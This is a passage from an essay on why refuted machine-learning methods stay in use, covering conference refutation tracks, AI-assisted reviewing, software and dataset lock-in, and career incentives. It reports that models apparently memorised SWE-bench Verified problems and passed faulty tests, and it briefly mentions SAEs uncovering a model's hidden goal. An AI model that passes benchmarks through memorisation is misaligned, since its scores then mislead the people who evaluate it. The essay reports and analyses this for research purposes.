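Schaeffer and colleagues want the main conferences to create a separate track for refutations. They prefer the term "refutations and critiques" to "reproducibility" because a repeatable experiment can still fail to support the conclusion drawn from it. A critic may accept every number in a paper but object to an unrealistic assumption or a misleading interpretation.

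Reviewers for the track would ask whether a criticism is rigorous, concerns a central claim and helps later research. They would also consider how influential the criticised paper is, and reject quarrels over minor details or credit. The original authors could respond, and the conference would then link the criticism to the paper, as a journal does with an erratum. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot. They cite as precedent the datasets and benchmarks track, which NeurIPS created because ordinary reviewing gave people too little incentive to do that work.

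One objection is that the main tracks already accept important refutations, as the award to Agarwal and colleagues shows. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that such papers have a harder time in review because many reviewers don't care about the work under criticism and a few have ties to it. This is plausible, but the evidence is again anecdotal. A better test would compare acceptance rates for refutations and other papers of similar quality, and ICLR's public reviews might make that possible.

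A track could also encourage petty or hostile papers, or organised campaigns against well-known researchers. Refutations can themselves be wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues mention critics of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" image defence, who had to revise their claims after finding errors in their own experiments. The proposed safeguards are strict standards of evidence and several rounds of discussion with the original authors. Both would take a lot of expert time, which ICLR's organisers say is already too scarce for ordinary submissions.

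Links and prestige may also achieve less than Schaeffer and colleagues hope. Even in the *American Economic Review*, papers that cite a criticised paper usually don't cite the published comment. A visible notice on the criticised paper's page would probably help more than a separate article that readers have to find.

NeurIPS published the proposal in its position paper track in 2025. By early December 2026, none of the three conferences appeared to have adopted it. ICLR's 2027 call for papers does not mention a refutations track. NeurIPS has taken up parts of the idea with its negative results category and reproducibility track, but it did not promise in either announcement to link criticised papers to the criticism. A critical paper with a correct but unsurprising result and no reproduced experiment may not fit well in either the category or the track.

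### Reviewing the plan before the results

A conference could decide whether to accept some papers before anyone knows their results, so that the results can't affect the decision. NeurIPS workshops tried this form of preregistration in 2020 and 2021. Researchers submitted a hypothesis and a plan for review, then ran the experiments.

None of the three main tracks uses this format. It suits an expensive experiment that takes months, such as training a large model, better than one that a researcher can finish in an afternoon. With a quick experiment, nobody can easily tell whether the researcher saw the result before writing the plan. Researchers also often revise a method many times, which is difficult under a fixed plan. These problems matter less for a refutation, because the critic usually starts with a finished method and a stated claim. The critic and the original authors could agree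 in advance on which result would count against the method.

### Checking papers with AI

Software can already find some errors that reviewers miss. For its 2026 conference, ICLR used a system that extracted the references from each submission and looked for them in bibliographic databases and on the web. It produced many false alarms, such as when authors had translated a foreign title into English, so area chairs checked the flagged references and the programme chairs then checked them again. ICLR rejected a flagged paper only after at least three people had looked at it, and authors could appeal.

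This case was unusually easy because a cited work either exists or doesn't. It is harder to decide whether an experiment supports a conclusion, and the conferences disagree about how much of that judgement to give to AI. AAAI, another large AI conference, added an AI-written review to the two human ones in the first phase of its 2026 process, but didn't let the AI recommend a decision. ICML's *LLM Policy* for 2026 let some reviewers use a language model to understand a paper or polish their prose, but barred all reviewers from asking it to identify the paper's strengths and weaknesses.

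NeurIPS planned an experiment for 2026, the *AI reviewing experiment*, to compare reviews written without AI, with free use of a language model, and with more structured help. Area chairs rate the reviews without knowing which group each came from. Their ratings may show whether AI makes reviews more useful to the people who decide which papers to accept. The organisers would also need papers with known errors to find out whether AI helps reviewers catch mistakes.

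AI could make experiments much easier to repeat, but low-effort attempts can fail to test the original paper's claims. In one entry to the *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, a participant called JIghomena chose a paper about a method for training and running language models on long texts, but did not use the method. Instead, JIghomena gave ten mathematics problems to an existing commercial model, Claude Haiku 4.5, let it try each one twice and reported that it solved 30%. The entry's explanation refers to what most of the conference's language-model papers claim, which suggests a template meant for many papers. One entry cannot represent the whole challenge, and JIghomena acknowledged that this one was "toy-scale". But its result is not evidence about the original paper, whether it is counted as a successful or a failed reproduction.

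The same tools also add to the reviewers' workload. ICLR's organisers complain that AI systems produce "paper-shaped objects" for users who cannot check the claims in them. For 2027 they limited each author to 20 submissions, and newcomers to one paper that has no qualified reviewer among its authors. Refutations are at least as easy to mass-produce as other papers. The limits may affect students most, who have written many of the reproduction studies.

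AI models also seem to be poor judges of which research matters, at least in AI safety. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose between the two projects in each of 92 pairs of proposed safety projects. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so the model may have done little better than guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

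Researchers can re-test only a fraction of what conferences publish, and choosing which claims are worth re-testing takes the kind of judgement that *TASTE* measures. A model that can't pick the better proposal might still be good at spotting a badly tuned baseline in a finished paper. But if researchers let current models choose what to re-test, they may get many correct checks of papers that nobody was relying on.

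## Software, released models and datasets that keep a method in use

Tooling lock-in is the continued use of a method because software, trained models, data and skills already exist for it. By the time a critic publishes a refutation, programmers may have released a free software package for the method, teachers may have written courses around it, and companies may have built products on it. All of these can stay in use even after a conference accepts the refutation.

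### Why nobody switches alone

Lock-in usually starts when someone packages a method so that users can run it with a line or two of code. People write tutorials for the package and build other software that depends on it. Students keep using it in their first jobs, and readers and reviewers get used to its charts. A better method may take only an afternoon to install, but its first users have to work without tutorials, compatible software or readers who understand its charts.

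Economists say a tool has increasing returns to adoption when each new user makes it more valuable to the others. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) showed that an economy can then settle on a technology that isn't the best available, and that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not dislodge it.

His model, which he first set out in a 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, has two technologies, A and B, and two kinds of user, who arrive in random order and choose once. One kind naturally prefers A and the other prefers B. If a is what the first kind gets from A before anyone has adopted it, b is what they get from B, and every earlier adopter adds r, they will choose B anyway once

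(B's adopters) − (A's adopters) > (a − b)/r

If some users prefer A by 2 points and each adopter adds 0.01 points to a technology's value, those users will switch to B once it leads by more than 200 adopters. Both kinds of user then choose B, and its lead keeps growing. A chance run of early adopters can therefore decide which technology wins.

The same arithmetic can keep existing users on an old tool. Suppose a tool's value to a user is its quality plus 0.01 for each other user. An old tool of quality 2 has 900 users, and a new one of quality 6 has 50.

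| Users | Payoff from the old tool | Payoff from the new tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 900 on the old tool, 50 on the new | 11 | 6.5 |
| 675 on the old tool, 275 on the new | 8.75 | 8.75 |
| All 950 on the same tool | 11.5 | 15.5 |

Everyone would be better off if everyone moved, but anyone who moves alone drops from 11 points to about 6.5. A 2-point bonus for moving would not persuade anyone to do it. If a little over 225 people moved together, the rest would gain by following them.

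If a negative result shows that the old tool doesn't work, its quality falls from 2 to 0. Its total benefit to a user is still 9, so nobody switches. This is plausible for a researcher who mainly needs a chart that reviewers will recognise. It is less plausible for an engineer who needs the right answer, because a popular tool that gives wrong answers is useless to them.

The example also depends on how much value each additional user adds to a tool. If each one added 0.001 instead of 0.01, the old tool would be worth 2.9 and the new one 6.05, and people would switch without any coordination. An encyclopedia article on *Path Dependence* gives the example of railways, which gain a lot from using the same track gauge as their neighbours. Matching other users usually matters less with software, since a data scientist can install two packages and run both.

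Economists who doubt the importance of lock-in point out that the claim requires a better alternative to exist, as an article hosted by FindLaw explains. Even when one exists, keeping the old tool is sensible if learning the new one takes more effort than the benefit justifies. In the example, that benefit is 4.5 points for an old user if everybody switches.

### SHAP as the easy choice

SHAP, the attribution method whose scores many users misread, is also a free Python package that anyone can install with one command, according to its page on PyPI, the main public library of Python software. An undated snapshot on ClickHouse's *shap* page shows 7.5 million downloads in a month and 301 million in total. Companies' servers often reinstall packages automatically, so SHAP must have far fewer users than downloads. Other programmers have built on SHAP with packages such as explainerdashboard,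 which turns a model's SHAP scores and other charts into an interactive web page. It had about 29,000 downloads in a month, according to Ecosyste.ms' *pypi.org "shap-values" keyword* listing.

A package's ready-made charts can also lead people to use a method for something it wasn't designed to do. SHAP scores explain one prediction at a time, but many users want to know which features matter to the model overall. The package offers a ranking of features by the average absolute value of their scores over the training data. *Summarize with Caution* (2022) calls such rankings "makeshift", because nobody designed the underlying scores to describe a whole model. Suppose one feature raises the predicted risk of one patient in a hundred by 0.3 and barely affects the rest. Its average is about 0.006, so it ranks below a feature that moves every patient's risk by 0.01, even though a hospital might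 care much more about the first feature.

Kaur, Nori and colleagues, in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), watched 11 data scientists use interpretability tools. Each received a model that predicted people's incomes and either the SHAP package or a package for generalised additive models, which are simple enough for a chart to show exactly how they use each feature. The researchers had planted faults in the data. For instance, they had changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average, which made predicted incomes jump at that age. Four of the 11 noticed this, and only one noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" were three names for the same thing.

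Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. Few participants in the project could accurately describe what the charts showed, even with a standard tutorial. Many leaned towards deploying the model despite seeing suspicious things in it. Some did so even when the explanations they saw were nonsensical, though experienced participants did this less. The researchers attribute some of the misplaced trust to the tools being publicly available.

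No group worked without a tool, so the study can't show that the tools made anyone's judgement worse. Participants also over-trusted the additive models, whose charts are exact, so the problem isn't specific to SHAP's faults. But the study suggests how a refutation could fail to reach users, since someone who trusts a package because it is public and popular has little reason to look for papers that criticise it.

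In a later paper, Kaur (2024) cites several other studies in which practitioners and members of the public misused or over-trusted interpretability tools. Experience may reduce these problems. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) interviewed and observed 23 data scientists and found that novices used these tools out of curiosity, while experts cared about efficiency and were more cautious. Their caution should make experts more receptive to a negative result, but their concern for efficiency also gives them a reason to keep using whatever is already installed.

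Reviewers' expectation of a familiar method is the least documented link in the chain. Zhou and colleagues surveyed genetics papers, many of which relied on a single interpretability method without justifying the choice. Reviewers had evidently accepted these papers, but this is only indirect evidence, because it shows that reviewers tolerate the habit rather than demand it.

### Sparse autoencoders that anyone can download

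Google DeepMind's interpretability team released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025, after publishing its disappointing results on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In the announcement, Google DeepMind researchers wrote that they had "deprioritized fundamental research on tools like SAEs". But in the accompanying technical paper, the team gives "a surge of recent work using SAEs" as the reason for the release, and says it was encouraged by the research that the first Gemma Scope had made possible. Much as in Arthur's model, papers that used the free tools had become a reason to release more of them.

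According to the technical paper, a full set of SAEs takes a lot of compute to train compared with simpler methods such as linear probes. For this release, Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters. It believes this is the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI laboratory. Users avoid almost all of that work, because they can load one of the trained SAEs in a few lines of code with SAELens, a free software library. Google DeepMind shows how to do this and recommends which sizes to choose. Someone who wants a linear probe still has to collect labelled examples, so the release can make an SAE easier to start using than a probe.

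Tutorials also make it easy for beginners to start using the models. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models, hosts a demonstration of the new suite with a tutorial notebook. Google DeepMind directs newcomers to an introduction on the same site, which is based on the first suite. ARENA, a training programme for AI safety researchers, was to replace the 2024 SAEs in its teaching material with the new ones.

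The team kept most of its 2024 training procedure, trained its SAEs for chat models by fine-tuning those it had made for the base models, and saved training time by starting its multi-layer tools from finished single-layer ones. Arthur calls this kind of improvement through accumulated experience "learning by using". It makes the next SAE easier to build, but it doesn't make SAEs any more likely to be the right tool.

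The surge of work that the researchers cite concerned how models carry out several steps of reasoning, whereas their own negative result concerned detecting harmful requests, so this is not simply a case of people promoting a method they know has failed. The researchers did not count the papers or check how many needed SAEs, so their account does not show whether the surge reflected the method's success or its availability. They also acknowledge that the field has no agreed measure of an SAE's quality.

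Neuronpedia, too, supports more than one method. The menu above Google DeepMind's original demonstration now includes natural language autoencoders and the Jacobian lens, two newer methods from Anthropic. A competing method on the same website, with the same audience and similar tutorials, starts with much less of a disadvantage than the new tool in the worked example.

### Withdrawn data that stayed in use

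Datasets offer better evidence than software, because a dataset can have a clear withdrawal date and papers usually name the data they used. In April 2019 the creators of two large datasets withdrew them: DukeMTMC, videos of people on Duke University's campus, and MS-Celeb-1M, Microsoft's collection of photographs of faces. The objections were mainly about privacy and surveillance, not accuracy, so these weren't refuted methods, but they show what happens when the owner of a widely used research tool tries to withdraw it.

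For *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), Peng, Mathur and Narayanan read about 20% of the papers that cited DukeMTMC, MS-Celeb-1M or their derivatives, meaning datasets and models that other people had made from them. In that sample, papers published in 2020 used DukeMTMC or a derivative 73 times and MS-Celeb-1M or a derivative 54 times. Multiplying by five gives roughly 365 and 270 uses that year. Peng and colleagues treat their counts as minimums because they could not find every derivative. In a blog post written during the study, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, they reported that at least 135 papers had used the Duke data after the takedown, many of them at leading conferences.

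The datasets had not disappeared after the withdrawal, although some of the 2020 papers must have come from projects started before it. Peng and colleagues also could not say how often researchers would have used the data without the withdrawal.

Most of the continued use was of derivative datasets. Peng and colleagues could no longer find the original Duke videos, but two datasets with images from them were still available. One of these, DukeMTMC-ReID, consists of cropped pictures for testing whether software can recognise the same person on different cameras, and researchers used it far more than the original. Researchers need to test a new recognition program on the same pictures as earlier programs to compare their scores, so a test set becomes more valuable with every paper that uses it, regardless of what its owner has said since.

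MS-Celeb-1M had spread even further. Copies of the original dataset remained on two file-sharing sites, and programmers had posted face-recognition models trained on it in 21 public code repositories, 20 of which were still available. Someone who downloads one of these models may never see the dataset's name. The dataset's licence allowed only non-commercial research, but the models in 18 of the 21 repositories had licences that allowed commercial use.

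The creators also gave users little reason to stop. Microsoft replaced the dataset's website with filler text and told a journalist that it had removed the data "because the research challenge is over". One of the Duke researchers apologised publicly for breaking ethics rules but did not explain this on the dataset's page, which stopped working, so a researcher who found the broken link could easily have taken it for neglect.

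Use of MS-Celeb-1M may have fallen later. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that used it in December 2022, and compared this with the earlier 21. But its researchers searched Google for the dataset's name, so they could have missed models whose descriptions don't mention it, and the true decline was probably smaller.

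### How a benchmark lost its users

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing models, and people choose one partly because everyone else reports scores on it. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems from 12 public Python projects. A model receives the code and a description of a bug, writes a fix, and succeeds if the fix passes tests it cannot see. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, and AI companies soon began quoting scores on it whenever they launched a model.

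In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. One test required a function with a particular name that the problem description never mentioned, so a correct repair under any other name would fail. OpenAI also found that models from three companies, including its own, could recite parts of the problems or their official solutions, which they must have seen during training. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, while admitting that this was "not perfect" either.

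Other organisations did not all follow:

- In June 2026, a comparison in R&D World (2026) had no SWE-bench Verified score for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but Anthropic had reported 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5 and 95.0% for Claude Fable 5.
- Epoch AI, a research group, now labels the benchmark "Flawed", but Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page still displays results. The group had rebuilt its testing system and re-run important models eleven days before OpenAI's statement.
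- Vals AI, a company that tests models, went on adding new ones until at least September. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) page then says it has stopped because scores have "saturated", meaning that the best models are too close to the maximum to tell apart. It does not mention the faulty tests.

The high scores are themselves suspicious. OpenAI's 59.4% comes to 82 faulty problems, which it considered extremely difficult or impossible to pass as written. The top model on Vals AI's list solved 97% of the 500 problems and failed only 15, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82. Perhaps it was good at guessing what the hidden tests required, but memorization is a more obvious explanation for at least some of those passes. Either way, a small lead near the top of the list is weak evidence that one model programs better than another.

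Use fell within about seven months, but the audit was not the only reason. Vals AI might have continued using the benchmark if scores had stayed around 80%. The history also fits the worked example in one respect, because OpenAI, a large and influential user, named a replacement that others could switch to together. By June, The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* was comparing models on SWE-bench Pro. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) adopted it too, although its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes having to apply a number of fixes before CAIS's scores came near OpenAI's.

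*Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) gives a reason why a benchmark should be easier to retire than a training dataset. Developers seldom train a model for a particular benchmark any more, so testers can compare existing models on a replacement benchmark straight away. If a training dataset were withdrawn, developers would have to rebuild the models trained on it.

It is harder to say how often faults push benchmarks out of use. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) found documented quality problems in 40 of the 60 benchmarks it examined. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) reports that benchmarks widely regarded as saturated appear less often in companies' recent reports than active ones do. This is partly true by definition, because the active group includes only benchmarks that remain in those reports.

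### Customers and rules that call for an explanation

Some of the demand for explanations comes from people who never read interpretability research. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes AI systems for diagnosing cancer as high-risk. According to Fotopoulos's summary of the law, a provider must make such a system transparent enough for users to interpret its output and use it appropriately. A provider might meet this requirement with clear instructions, careful testing and a plain account of when the system fails, but a heat map is quicker to add and looks more like an explanation.

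In the earlier example's terms, a customer who wants an explanation but doesn't check it adds the same number of points to every method that produces one, accurate or not. If the customer also prefers a method they have heard of, the old tool gets extra points.

Fotopoulos cites research that found a mismatch between the technical features developers add and the information clinicians need, and warns that explanations could become a "checkbox" feature. This is a concern about incentives, not a finding about how companies have responded to the law. The Act also requires risk management and robustness, which a strict regulator could interpret as requiring tests of explanations as well as predictions. But buyers and regulators have often accepted limited testing even of the predictions. A review that Fotopoulos cites found that only 33 of 717 radiology devices authorised by the US Food and Drug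 Administration had undergone prospective testing, in which researchers plan the study before following new patients.

### Cheaper tools for critics

Shared tools help critics as well as users. Athalye and colleagues could have refuted the image defences with far less effort if the designers had released working code. Kaur and colleagues could study how people misuse SHAP partly because the package was public. CAIS could check OpenAI's coding scores because the problems were public, and it measured 54.7% for one model where OpenAI had reported 57.7%.

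The Gemma Scope 2 researchers encouraged critics to use their suite. Their technical paper lists questions for critics to investigate, including whether SAEs can beat simple baselines on practical tasks and whether they combine features that are really independent. For some sizes, the suite includes SAEs that differ only in the random numbers used to start training. A sceptic can check whether two of these found the same features without having to train either. If the results are bad, defenders can't easily blame them on poor training by the sceptic, as they could if critics had to train their own SAEs.

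*Multimodal datasets* (2021) audited a public collection of 400 million captioned images and found pornography and racist stereotypes. It says that closing a dataset after such an audit is often "a step backwards", because researchers lose access while the underlying problems remain. Companies can also keep training models on private collections that no outsider can inspect.

However, a public release attracts users more readily than critics. Anyone can load an SAE in a few lines of code. A user then gets a list of features at once, but a critic still has to design a fair test, run the baselines and find somewhere to publish the result.

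## Career incentives, and the case for keeping a challenged method

If a better tool takes an afternoon to install and a researcher still doesn't switch, the software can't be the only reason. The researcher may be protecting their career, or may think that the refutation is wrong or that the method deserves more time. Both explanations have formal models, but there is much less evidence about how often either one holds.

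### How weak methods spread without anyone intending it

Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, simulated 100 laboratories that compete to publish. Nobody in the model cheats or plans a career. The laboratories differ in effort, e, which runs from 1 to 100 and stands for all the care they take to avoid false positives. Care takes time, so the chance that a laboratory starts a study in a given time step is

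h = 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e

A study of a true hypothesis gives a positive result with probability W, and a study of a false one does so with probability

α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e)

Suppose W is 0.8, one new hypothesis in ten is true, and journals accept every positive result from a new study but no negative ones. The formulas then give these averages for 100 time steps:

| Effort | Studies started | True findings published | False findings published |
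| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 75 | 62.5 | 5.0 | 2.8 |
| 15 | 76.5 | 6.1 | 13.8 |
| 1 | 100 | 8.0 | 60.0 |

The least careful laboratory publishes almost nine times as many papers as the most careful one, but 88% of the findings it publishes are false. It still publishes more true findings than the most careful laboratory, but readers can't tell which findings are true.

In the simulations, the oldest of ten randomly chosen laboratories closed after each step, and the most successful of another ten founded a new one. The new laboratory inherited its founder's methods with small random changes, much as a prolific professor's students take the professor's habits to their first jobs. Effort fell towards its minimum, although no laboratory chose to reduce it.

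Replication slowed the decline but did not stop it. In Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, a laboratory whose result failed to replicate lost 100 times what it had gained from publishing the paper, and in some runs half of all studies were replications. With enough replication, careful laboratories did better on average. But a few careless ones avoided failed replications by luck and had the highest scores, so new laboratories copied them.

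*Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the simulation from its written description and reproduced four of the five main results. The fifth had come from a coding error. In the corrected version, laboratories briefly do almost nothing but careless replications, because replications are always publishable. Effort eventually falls so low that false discoveries are rewarded more than replications, so the original conclusion still holds.

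The real-world evidence is weaker. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering papers from 1960 to 2011. The average study had a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and this did not improve over five decades, even though a well-known paper had pointed out the problem in 1962. Selection for publication quantity would explain the lack of improvement, but so would confusion about statistics or a lack of money for larger samples. Smaldino and McElreath acknowledge that many hiring committees try to judge quality. According to a 2019 follow-up, *Open science and modified funding lotteries*, this kind of selection needs only a bottleneck in hiring or promotion and a measure of success that people can raise without doing better research.

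In this model, a heat map is a low-effort method because it takes minutes and always yields a figure, while a laboratory experiment to check it may take months. Only 2.81% of the genetics papers that Zhou and colleagues surveyed had tested an interpretation with such an experiment.

### Judges who favour their own school

*Persistence of false paradigms in low-power sciences* (Akerlof and Michaillat, 2018) models a field with two schools of thought, one closer to the truth than the other. Senior scientists train students in their own school and decide who gets a permanent job, and nobody changes schools. The better school produces better research on average, so unbiased judges would reject fewer of its candidates. The field's power is the chance that an unbiased judge rejects a candidate from the worse school.

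Suppose unbiased judges would reject 50% of the better school's candidates and 60% of the worse school's, but the actual judges have a modest bias toward their own school. Compared with unbiased judges, those from the better school are a fifth less likely to reject its candidates or to promote the worse school's, while those from the worse school are a fifth more likely to do either. The rejection rates then depend on which school the judges come from.

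| Share of judges from the better school | Better school's candidates promoted | Worse school's candidates promoted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 42% | 46% |
| 22% | 44% | 44% |
| 50% | 50% | 40% |

If the better school starts with less than about 22% of the judges, its share shrinks to zero, even though its research is better and both schools are equally biased. If unbiased judges rejected more than about 67% of the worse school's candidates, the better school would win from any starting share. Low power can therefore stop a field from correcting itself, not just slow the correction.

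Akerlof and Michaillat illustrate this with historical cases. Few astronomers accepted Copernicus's sun-centred system until after 1609, when telescopes gave them observations that were hard to explain away. In surgery, good tests existed but had no influence on promotion. Trainees became breast-cancer surgeons by showing they could perform a radical mastectomy, a debilitating operation. In 1961 a surgeon called Crile published figures showing that patients lived just as long after smaller operations. Seven years later, 86% of breast-cancer operations in the United States were still radical. A randomised trial confirmed Crile's finding only in 1981.

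These cases fit the model but don't test it, because Akerlof and Michaillat chose them as illustrations. The assumption that nobody changes sides is also too strong for AI research. Rajamanoharan and Nanda, for example, helped develop sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and then helped show where they fail. The idea of power is more useful because it may help explain why researchers on image defences, who had a decisive test, changed their standards within a few years, while researchers who study written reasoning still have no agreed test.

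The physicist Max Planck said that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied research after the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists who were still active. They compared these scientists' 3,076 small subfields with 31,142 similar ones whose eminent scientists were still alive.

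After a star scientist died, former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than expected, and everyone else published 8.6% more. Most of the newcomers had done little or no work in the subfield before, and they rarely built on the star's papers. The number of papers by non-collaborators that reached the most-cited 1% rose by about 38%.

The stars do not seem to have kept outsiders out directly. Only three of the 452 stars had served on the panels that award US government health grants in the five years before they died, and another three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a leading figure. Consistent with this, the number of outsiders' papers rose by about 13% after a more heavily cited star died, but by only about 4% after a less cited star died.

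The study is good evidence that a prominent scientist can affect who works on a subject, but it provides little evidence about refuted methods. Azoulay and colleagues found no sign that the newcomers generally overturned accepted views in the field, and they warn against applying the results to sciences that are organised differently. They also note that earlier studies found little support for the idea that established scientists are slower than novices to accept a major new theory.

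### Careers in machine learning

Machine learning researchers compete for jobs, and their success is easily measured by the number of papers they publish at leading conferences. The field has no dataset like the one Azoulay and colleagues built, and the evidence that career incentives keep refuted methods in use is mostly anecdotal. For example, Jordan's belief that nobody would value a paper about the badly tuned optimiser is one person's prediction about how others would react.

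Deadlines could have a similar effect. A student who learns a month before a deadline that a simple baseline matches their method can rewrite the paper, wait for the next conference or leave the baseline out. No one seems to have counted how often students do each.

Researchers may keep a method because they have put time into learning it, but the best-documented case is evidence against this explanation. DeepMind's interpretability team had spent years on SAEs and still cut back its research on them soon after its own negative results. Switching may have been unusually easy for the team, because a company can move its researchers to another project. It is harder for someone who is halfway through a doctorate on SAEs or has a grant to study them. If time spent learning a method matters, SAE research should have declined more slowly at universities than at companies after March 2025. Comparing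 the number of papers from each over time would partly test this, although universities may also have had other reasons to continue.

Few of the people who openly defended refuted findings in psychology had worked on the original studies, so personal stakes explain little of that defence. This is consistent with Smaldino and McElreath's model, in which a weak method spreads through people who learned it from a successful laboratory and have no particular wish to defend it.

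### What a failed test refutes

The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906 that an experiment never tests a hypothesis by itself. To get a prediction P from a method or theory M, a researcher also needs auxiliary assumptions, such as that the instruments work and the data are suitable:

if M and A₁ and A₂ and A₃, then P

If P is false, at least one of the four is false, but logic does not determine which. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem because W. V. Quine extended Duhem's point from physics to all knowledge.

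Nineteenth-century astronomers twice had to decide whether to keep a theory that seemed to conflict with observations. Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory, rejected the assumption that all the planets were known, and calculated where another one must be. In 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that position. Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, so Le Verrier proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan. Nobody ever found it, and in 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit by replacing Newton's theory.

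AI researchers sometimes have good reason to blame an auxiliary assumption for a negative result. Integrated Gradients, an attribution method, did poorly on the original randomisation tests partly because the testers had removed the plus and minus signs from the maps. With the signs restored, it passed the weight randomisation test. Smith and colleagues checked an assumption behind their own negative result, that training SAEs on general text had not hurt the SAEs' performance. Tuning the SAEs on conversations closed about half the gap with a linear probe, so the assumption was partly wrong, but the SAEs still did worse than the probe.

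Anyone can always blame an auxiliary assumption for a failed test, so being able to do so is a poor defence. Around 1970, the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos proposed that people should judge a whole series of changes to a theory instead of a single test. He called a research programme progressive if its changes lead to new predictions and some of these come true, as with Neptune, and degenerating if its supporters only adjust it to fit results that have already gone against it. By this standard the defenders of vitamin E had a degenerating programme, because none of their many explanations for the failed trials led to a new prediction that came true.

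SAEs are harder to classify. Researchers have used them to find things they had not been told to look for, including a model's hidden goal. But new designs that fix known faults have not reliably recovered the true features of artificial data.

Lakatos thought a scientist could rationally stay with a degenerating programme indefinitely, as long as they admitted its poor record, since it might recover. Paul Feyerabend objected that under a standard with no time limit, nobody would ever have to stop. That is a serious problem for someone deciding what to work on next. Lakatos's distinction is more useful to a funder or a reader, who can compare the recent records of several programmes without ruling any out.

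### The danger of giving up too early

Even if most researchers should drop a method, the field may be better off if some keep it. Zollman (2007), in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, concluded that a scientific community can be more reliable when its members know less about each other's results.

In his model, doctors choose between an old treatment that works 50% of the time and a new one that works 50.1% of the time, but they know only that the new one's rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%. In each round, every doctor gives 1,000 patients whichever treatment they think is better, then uses the rules of probability to update their belief based on their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with.

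Suppose a doctor is 53% confident in the new treatment, and it then helps only 480 of 1,000 patients. The doctor's confidence falls to 49%, so the doctor goes back to the old treatment. A result at least that bad happens about one time in ten. If all the doctors share their results, a run of bad luck can make everyone who is nearly undecided switch back at the same time. Once nobody uses the new treatment, the doctors learn nothing more about it and never discover their mistake. Wrongly choosing the new treatment would have been easier to correct, because using it produces data. If the doctors are arranged in a ring and each hears only from two neighbours, unlucky results spread more slowly, and somebody is more likely to still be using the new treatment when better results come in.

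Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, repeated the simulations with a wider range of settings and found that the benefit of less contact was mostly confined to difficult problems. The benefit required few researchers, small batches of data and two options that were almost equally good. With ten doctors and 1,000 patients each, the ring's advantage was under two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and it vanished at 52.5%. With 100 doctors and the original 50.1%, the fully connected group still got the right answer 99.12% of the time, in an average of 20 rounds. The ring got it 100% of the time but took an average of 1,977 rounds.

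Rosenstock and colleagues point out better ways to avoid a premature decision than keeping researchers ignorant. A community can demand more data before it settles a question, or some members can go on testing the option that looks worse. *Better than best* supports a related point with a different model, in which a group can get stuck on a mediocre solution if everyone always copies the best one available.

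There is a little evidence from real research that independence matters. *Social Connection Induces Cultural Contraction* (2018) describes a study of published claims about how drugs affect genes. Claims from centralised communities of researchers were much less likely to replicate, which the paper attributes to a lack of independence between their experiments. However, the study concerns false claims that a community accepted, whereas Zollman worries about good ideas that a community drops.

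The history of ulcer research, philosophers' favourite example of a good idea dropped too early, has not held up well. In 1954 Palmer, a prominent American gastroenterologist, reported finding no bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 people. The usual story is that his study led doctors to abandon the idea that bacteria cause ulcers, until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed in the 1980s that it was right. For *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) searched 162 papers on the causes of ulcers from the decade before Palmer's study. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, so researchers in the English-speaking world had already largely lost interest. Radomski and colleagues argue that other clear examples of good ideas dropped too early may be hard to find, partly because a widely read mistake also attracts more critics.

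Zollman's argument therefore justifies some persistence on hard questions. It gives little support to people who still use SAEs to detect a known concept such as harmful requests, where a linear probe is clearly better and anyone can collect more data. It is more relevant to using SAEs for discovery, because researchers have few good tests of how well methods do this and the differences between them may be small.

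### Neural networks after 1969

Neural networks are the usual example of a method that recovered after negative results. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, a machine that multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the results and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book of proofs about what such machines cannot do.

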